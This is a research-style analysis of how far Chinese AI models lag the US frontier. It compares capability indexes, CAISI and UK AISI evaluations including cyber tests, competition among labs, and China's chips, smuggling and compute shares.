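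Raschka's figures for the three Chinese models fall from 130 days to 95 to 64. The ECI results show a different pattern. Because developers release models only every few months, a follower usually scores between two earlier leaders. Its lag is at least the time since the first higher-scoring leader came out, and at most the time since the last lower-scoring leader came out. Drawing a straight line between the two leaders gives a central estimate.

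| Model | Weights released | Progress Index | ECI, limits | ECI, central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 34 to 130 days | 81 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | 144 to 172 days | 159 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 148 to 195 days | 177 days |

The ECI columns are based on Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, except for K3.1 Pro, which came too late to be included. Its score of 162 is the one StanislavKrym used on LessWrong. StanislavKrym matched K3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7 in the September table) and got a lag of six months. Matching it with Claude Fable 5 (162.5), which is less than one ECI point above GPT-5.5 Pro, would shorten the lag to four and a half months.

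The limits for R1 are so wide that its lag may not have doubled since. The disagreement over the two Kimi models is harder to dismiss, because both of Raschka's figures are far below the ECI's lower limits.

### Kimi K3 on three indexes

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's commanding lead in advanced AI was gone, but Moonshot's own *Kimi K3* acknowledged that the model's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

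*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (which is separate from the Progress Index), behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. The day after the launch, the analyst scaling01 (2026) used these scores to estimate K3's lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. K3 fell between Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, so it was about a month and a half behind. But scaling01 also calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5, which put K3 about five months behind.

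The later official score supports the longer figure. Epoch AI gives K3 an ECI of 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it was announced. The score's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months. Even the low end of that range is twice the lag on the Intelligence Index.

Weighting is part of the explanation. The Intelligence Index is an average whose makers choose the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives each of four test categories a quarter of the weight. When K3 came out, agent tasks and fairly short programming problems made up 58% of the weight, according to scaling01, who thinks the index measures everyday usefulness better than general capability. The ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks that best separate strong models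 from weak ones.

But the weighting cannot explain the whole difference. The Progress Index is also an item response theory estimate, as Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* explains, and it puts K3 about three months behind. The rest of the difference presumably comes mostly from the tests, and K3's results were very uneven. It came first in a human-preference ranking for web-interface programming, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that counts towards the ECI, it solved about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports both results.

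Moonshot's selection of tests favoured K3's strengths. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 counted 24 tests of vision or agent tasks among the 35, and no serious test of mathematics.

It is unclear which index is the better guide to a race in AI research, because that work needs both programming, where K3 is strong, and hard technical reasoning, where it is weak. All three indexes probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Epoch AI points to evidence that these models do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. It adds that the leading US companies do not always release their best models, which also makes the measured gap too small.

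Such tuning might explain some of the narrowing on Artificial Analysis' indexes. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 found that Chinese companies had been improving faster than American ones since some point between August and October 2025. The possible causes scaling01 lists include training aimed at the tested skills, distillation, luck, and the fact that following is easier than leading. If the trends continued, Chinese models would take the lead on this index in late 2027 but would never catch up on the ECI. The commentator thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so K3 is unlikely to be a breakthrough.

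K3 is also an example of how far the two kinds of lag can differ, since its forward-looking lag was roughly twice its backward-looking one. scaling01 measured the forward-looking lag against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April and whose ECI scaling01 estimated at 161. Moonshot's own trend would reach that level on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the launch, with a 90% interval beginning on 7 November. The trend for the best Chinese models as a group gave a lag of 11 months.

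Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, two weeks before the forecast interval began, with a reported ECI of 162. By the scores scaling01 used in July, that seemed to beat the forecast. But Epoch AI has since raised Claude Fable 5's ECI from 160 to 162.5, and if Mythos Preview's score needs a similar correction, K3.1 Pro has not quite matched it.

Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, two points below K3's July score, but only because the tests had changed in between. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this put it above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had ever ranked so high. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed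 models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). By then Anthropic had released a stronger model and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests again, so it is hard to tell how much of the wider gap was real.

### Why percentages do not help

Many reports express the gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, states that the gap between the top US and Chinese models has "closed almost completely", with the US leading by 2.7%.

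A percentage difference between two scores is meaningful only if the scale has a natural zero, as weight and distance do. Capability scales don't have one. GPT-4 scores 16% lower than GPT-5 on the published ECI, but 40% lower on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, which measures the same thing in different units. Benchmark accuracy does have a natural zero, but the size of a gap depends on the difficulty of the test, as the two predictions for GPT-4 and GPT-5 showed.

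A smaller percentage gap does not necessarily mean a shorter lag. In July, K3's ECI was 3% below the leader's, and the model was about five months behind. In December, K3.1 Pro's score on the Progress Index was 8% below the leader's, but the model was only three months behind. Converting a 2.7% gap into months requires knowing how fast the leaders were improving on the same scale. Without that rate, the gap could be a few weeks or most of a year.

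### The gap between laboratories

All these figures compare countries, or open models with closed ones, while the single-leading-lab assumption is about individual projects. The leading project's lead depends on its nearest rival in any country, so the Chinese lag only sets an upper limit on that lead. If two US companies were exactly level and every Chinese company were a year behind, the national gap would be large, but there would still be no single leader.

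The table below shows the best scores Epoch AI listed on 1 September 2026. The last column converts each deficit into time by dividing it by the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

| Laboratory | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
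| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 |

Anthropic led OpenAI by less than a month, and the scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the two were effectively level. Google, xAI and Meta were within the 3-to-9-month lag that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain's US competitors, but with OpenAI so close, Anthropic had no clear lead. The AI Futures Project's newer story, which puts two US competitors a month behind OpenBrain, is closer to these figures than *AI 2027* is.

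The order in the middle of the table means little. Moonshot leads Google by a fifth of a point, and Google's entry comes from its Flash series of smaller, faster models. By late October Google was level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index.

OpenAI made ten of the thirteen models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, while Google made two and Anthropic one. Google's two spells in the lead lasted 16 and 23 days, so OpenAI had held first place about 94% of the time until Claude Fable 5 appeared. Its margin was usually small, however. On 5 February 2026 it set a record with GPT-5.3 Codex, and on the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 1.2 points less, or about a month of progress. Ho and colleagues found similarly small gaps in late 2025, when the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier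 gained 0.55 a year. They concluded that the leading companies were probably a few months apart. One company can therefore be first nearly all the time without ever being far ahead. This is enough for Claim A, so the rest of the argument depends on Claim B.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has started to widen its lead. In July scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 18 ECI points a year and OpenAI 14. At those rates, Anthropic's lead would grow by about three months of frontier progress every year. Including Mythos Preview raises Anthropic's rate to 25 points a year, which would make the lead grow faster. Each trend is based on only a few models, and the data don't include either company's best unreleased work.

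Competition among the Chinese companies is closer. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the lead among Chinese models on the ECI changed ten times among DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Some of the margins were too small to be meaningful, but no company led for long. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts this with the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main competitors at the frontier. Gul lists more than a dozen Chinese companies with their own models, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi, and argues that China would stay near the frontier even if one or two of them failed.

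Gul makes a good argument about resilience. A fifth or sixth Chinese company half a year behind improves the odds that at least one Chinese company keeps up, but it doesn't reduce the leader's present margin. The improved odds would matter most if the other US companies dropped out of the race, as they do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, because the leader's nearest rival would then be Chinese.

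## Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test Chinese models partly on unpublished tasks, which developers cannot tune for. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and UK AISI concentrates on dangerous abilities such as hacking. In 2026 they estimated that the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the US frontier, and their figures for a single model differ by almost as much.

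### From DeepSeek V3.1 to DeepSeek V4 Pro

In September 2025 CAISI published test results for R1, its update R1-0528, and the newer DeepSeek V3.1. It compared them with four US models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks.

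CAISI's scores for R1 also show how much test conditions matter. On GPQA, a set of written science questions, CAISI measured 72.6%, close to the 71.5% DeepSeek had reported. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, it measured 25.4%, about half of DeepSeek's 49.2%. Scores on such tasks depend on the tools and the amount of text a tester allows, and CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench results tend to be lower than others'. Its comparisons between models are more reliable than its individual scores because every model has the same limits.

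CAISI next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. It scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40.0%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. These are the percentages of tasks that each model solved:

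| Test | Ability | Published | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | Yes | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract puzzles | No | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | Yes | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
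| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Yes | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

CAISI combined the results into one score, using a simpler method related to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

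V4 Pro was therefore 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month. A gap that size multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro had an even chance at some task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. US models had gained roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. At that pace, DeepSeek would need about 14 months to gain 460 points, so its forward-looking lag was much longer than eight months.

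### Why the same model is two, four or eight months behind

DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were around two months old. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a figure in between, with V4 Pro roughly four months behind the frontier. V4 Pro scores 155.2 on the index, and GPT-5, which was eight months old, scores 150. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so that difference equals about four and a half months of progress.

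Nearly all of the difference between DeepSeek's two-month figure and CAISI's eight-month figure comes from three tests that DeepSeek's report did not include. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the hacking exercises, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. On the six published tests outside hacking, V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 87.2%, so CAISI's results on those tests agree with DeepSeek's claim.

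Two of these three are held-out tests, whose tasks developers cannot see in advance, so leaked questions and tuning help little. But a held-out test can also show a longer lag because it measures something different, and abstract puzzles are quite unlike the work most developers train for.

Hacking and abstract reasoning each count for a fifth of CAISI's total, with one test apiece in the table. Software counts for another fifth, and PortBench makes up half of that. Multiplying each shortfall by its weight gives a rough division of the six months, with about four from the two unpublished tests and about two from the hacking exercises. Tuning for public tests could therefore explain at most about four months. It probably explains much less, because only PortBench has a published counterpart for the same kind of work, and PortBench accounts for little more than one month.

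Tuning may explain little of even that month. V4 Pro's score falls from 74% on SWE-bench to 44% on PortBench, but the score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, falls by about as much, from 73% to 41%. If DeepSeek had tuned for public tests much more than OpenAI did, V4 Pro should have scored below GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, which is hidden. More likely, PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from weaker ones, although OpenAI may tune its small models too.

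Epoch AI's figure is easier to reconcile with CAISI's. An error of 3 points either way on Epoch's index amounts to about two and a half months, which leaves only a month or two that the choice of tests would have to account for.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the tests of hacking

The next Chinese model that CAISI tested shows how sensitive these figures are to the choice of tests. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level overall with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag six months. Yet GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have nearly the same scores on every test they share except the hacking exercises, where GLM-5.2 is 7 points ahead. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, which presumably explains part of the apparent narrowing from eight months to six.

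UK AISI tested the same two models on hacking alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several simulated computer networks on which a model must carry out a long attack unaided.

| Measure | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
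|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all abilities | 8 months | 6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 4 months | About 8½ months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |

Epoch AI's index ranks the two models in the opposite order from both institutes. CAISI's partly unpublished tests show a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than the public index does, so government testing does not always make Chinese models look worse. Both models are further behind on the long attacks than on the short tasks. UK AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

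In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on one of these networks, an attack of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these averages:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best US models had done so six and seven times. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the steps are not equal amounts of work. The later ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 was further behind the leaders than the step counts suggest. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate entry point.

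K3 scored 32.2% on a separate benchmark of hacking ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. By contrast, K3 was only three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The joint assessment does not convert its results into a lag in months. thezvi estimated that K3 as a whole was at least four months behind and most likely six, and thought that benchmarks overstated its practical ability.

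The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness at hacking. US models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about other subjects. But GLM-5.2 does not fit this explanation well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind US models overall but only four months behind in hacking, where it matched Opus 4.6.

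Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap further by some accounts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found it comparable in some respects to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee cited both findings and concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly hacking.

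Other tests are less dramatic. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis based on a separate index of hacking ability, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, a lag not much longer than five months. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

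Neither institute appears to have published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's offensive hacking skills, so a hacking test would be a poor guide to its general ability.

### Disputes over the method

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the result. When CAISI published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI carried out the evaluation in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed it to assess Chinese models.

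CAISI's procedures address part of this. It chose its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to rule out errors. For GLM-5.2 it used Z.ai's instructions for the mathematics tests, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower. It also published the tests on which Chinese models won. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, found lags of similar length. But choosing tests in advance does not make the choice neutral, because CAISI had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek was weakest at hacking and software, and how much those subjects should count is a matter of judgement.

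Outsiders cannot check PortBench. CAISI promised a detailed description in May, but its July report contains only a short one. The secrecy makes the test useful, and there are partial checks. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, show a similar gap. Anyone with enough chips can also download a Chinese model and run their own private test on it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes one such test, in which K3 did well on short technical tasks.

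A less obvious problem is that CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but tests US models through cloud services, so its hidden tasks pass through machines it does not control. There is no evidence that a US company has trained on those tasks.

CAISI's cost comparisons are narrow. In 2025 it found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. In 2026 it compared V4 Pro with a single US model, GPT-5.4 mini, and counted only tasks that both had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI had excluded US models that cost much more per token, which leaves out the comparison many customers care about. UK AISI estimated that a long hacking run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, although Opus got further. On ordinary tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives average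 costs of $0.04 for V4 Pro and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI's narrower comparison is reasonable if the aim is to compare models of equal ability, but it has no bearing on the eight-month figure.

In the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the testers switched off the separate filters that US companies place around their models to block dangerous requests. Critics can also object that only the US models had safeguards removed, but a Chinese model that someone downloads and runs has no such filters. CAISI left the refusals trained into the models in place on both sides, and GLM-5.2 never refused the exploit-building tasks. Removing the filters therefore makes the comparison of ability fairer, though it also makes the measured gap larger than the gap between what ordinary users can get from each model.

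### Breadth of ability and AI research

These tests cover abilities that an average score hides. Chinese models have nearly caught up on mathematics and science exam questions, where the best models score too close to full marks to be distinguished. They are further behind on hidden programming tasks, abstract puzzles and long attacks. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent lags by six months in mid-2026, which is near the middle of the institutes' range.

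None of the tests has a model do AI research. PortBench comes closest, but the model only has to reproduce a finished program's behaviour in another language, while a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth the compute and work out why they failed. The simulated networks measure persistence over many hours, which automated research also needs, and V4 Pro lagged by over seven months on them, compared with five on short tasks. If research depends on the same persistence, Chinese laboratories may be further from automating it than their examination scores suggest. However, UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. Both institutes also tested Chinese models that had been released or were about to be, and the companies may use better ones for their own research.

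## Chips and computing power

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project explained why it expected a chip shortage to keep China behind. The argument starts from each country's share of the world's chips, but its conclusion depends on how many chips a single project can use.

### From a fivefold lead to a twofold one

The world's best AI chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that relies on equipment from the United States and its allies. Since 2022 the US has barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the chips suitable for AI development, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to hold through 2027, even with smuggling and more Chinese manufacturing. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as US companies, and export controls made their compute about 60% more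 expensive. China was therefore buying less than a sixth as much new compute as the US, too little to close the fivefold gap.

The fivefold US advantage in compute is split among companies, which helps explain why the lead is only a few months. The project estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the forecast, Beijing starts pooling its chips in 2026 and soon puts 10% of world compute into one national effort. US companies stay separate, and the largest company's share grows to between 15 and 20%. The table shows how much depends on the pooling, though only its first row is the project's own forecast.

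| Assumption | Largest US project | Largest Chinese project | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China pools two thirds of its compute | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5 to 2 times |
| China does not pool, and DeepSeek stays at 1% | 15–20% | 1% | 15 to 20 times |
| China pools everything | 15–20% | 15% | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Both countries pool two thirds | 50% | 10% | 5 times |

The 50% in the last row is also OpenBrain's share in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The project calls its forecast conservative because it assumes weak enforcement of export controls, rapid pooling of computing power in China and hardly any pooling in the United States.

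How much time is such an advantage worth? Alexander gives a rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, where he equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years. If equal multiples are worth equal amounts of time, then

lead = (1 to 2 years) × log₁₀(compute ratio)

A ratio of 1.5 to 2 gives about 2 to 7 months, close to the project's 3 to 6. A ratio of 15 to 20 gives 14 to 31 months.

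### Can talent make up for chips?

Many readers objected that China could compensate with talent. It has four times the US population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. AI Futures Project was unsure that this gives China an advantage, since US laboratories recruit worldwide. But it assumed, for the sake of argument, that China has two to four times as much talent and considered how much that would help.

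The project bases its answer on its model of automated AI research. In that model, AI systems enlarge the research workforce 1,000-fold, and each one is as productive as the best human researchers. With compute fixed, progress becomes only about 25 times faster, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The project argues that an advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" on that scale. It adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

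This dismisses talent too quickly. A 1,000-fold increase is about ten doublings, so a 25-fold speed-up averages 38% per doubling. At that rate, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it would make progress 1.9 times as fast. These gains are not negligible compared with a compute lead of 1.5 to 2 times. The true effect could be smaller, because the model's workforce is better than today's researchers as well as larger. It could also be larger, because the shortage of compute limits the first additional researchers less than later ones.

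The reply gives a good reason to think people cannot substitute for chips indefinitely. But a leader whose researchers are AI systems faces the same shortage, which also limits the acceleration that Claim B relies on.

### National shares and Huawei's output

The original shares agreed with the best data of the time. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a sevenfold gap. Because the two estimates use different methods, China's share may not have actually fallen. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by electrical power.

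Nobody knows precisely how much computing power China has. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk estimates about 2.8 million from the supply of chips, but is confident only of the order of magnitude. It reaches the same number from the needs of China's AI models, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the second estimate depends on an assumed utilisation rate. ChinaTalk calculates a minimum of 558,000, then multiplies it by five on the assumption that the whole stock of chips is only 20% utilised. Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) reports an industry ministry figure of 71.4% for the utilisation of the country's computing facilities, though this is not confined to AI chips.

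Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is nowhere near replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI expects these results for 2026:

| | Chips | H100-equivalents | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million | 3.9 |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's. To get a tenth of the two companies' combined output this year, China would need about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei supplies little more than a third of that. The rest would have to come from smaller Chinese chipmakers, legal imports or smuggling.

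The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. This part of the project's argument has held up well.

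### Export rules, smuggling and rented chips

The forecast assumed that the United States would enforce its controls badly, but did not anticipate that it would relax them. According to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony in favour of stricter controls, the administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December it also allowed the much more powerful H200.

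The Commerce Department then approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies in six months, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so if most of the approved chips were H200s, their combined computing power would roughly equal that of Huawei's output for 2026.

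Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the US government approved. EconoTimes (2026), in a report on the approvals, notes that the government's records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped". Beijing also restricted imports. It let in the first H200s only in August 2026, case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. At an assumed $30,000 each, those sales amount to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

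Smuggling has probably mattered more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. Chinese companies also seem to have found a legal way to get Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. Feith says a change in US rules in May 2025 apparently let their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy servers containing the chips, until the Commerce Department clarified a year later that the subsidiaries needed a licence.

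These figures exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent. A company in Shanghai can use a data centre in Malaysia or Virginia over the internet, and US rules generally allow it. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI compute by over 60%. An increase of that size would raise China's share of the world's compute from Epoch AI's figure of 10% to about 16%, close to the original premise. But Washington could cut off access to rented chips in a crisis, so a Chinese national project could not rely on them as much as on its own chips.

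### No national project so far

Beijing does not appear to have pooled its chips. In July 2026 officials presented a plan to link the country's computing centres into one grid, but *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) describes a decades-long effort to make computing available to everyone, like electricity. The forecasters acknowledged in August that they would probably have heard by then if the government had merged China's AI projects.

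Beijing may not want to race to build the most advanced AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about building AI with general human abilities. Alexander also thinks China's leaders do not really believe in superintelligence and are content to follow a year or two behind.

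The largest Chinese sites are still small by US standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the largest US site, Colossus 2. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek is planning a site of roughly one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The completed site would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio of computing to power, although newer chips might raise that figure.

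OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts this at 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both rates continue, OpenAI will have 18 to 27% by the end of 2027, which is within or above the range AI 2027 predicted for the leading US laboratory.

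By the rule of thumb above, China without pooled computing power should be 14 to 31 months behind. The lag estimated from government tests is four to eight months. The 1% figure for DeepSeek may be out of date, and companies such as Alibaba have more, but computing power alone does not explain how close Chinese models are. Leaked methods and copying presumably account for some of the difference. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives another reason. A country short of chips can still give enough to a few important training runs, though the shortage limits how many companies can compete at the frontier and how widely they can offer their models. RAND expects the controls to hurt more as training runs grow.

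If so, the present lag may understate China's disadvantage once AI systems do the research, because running thousands of them takes a great deal of compute continuously, while a single large training run needs it only for a limited time.

The same data give less support to the idea of a single leader within the United States. Anthropic had at least 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and was probably growing faster than OpenAI. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI could not tell whether Google DeepMind had more available than OpenAI. Companies can also concentrate compute without merging. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

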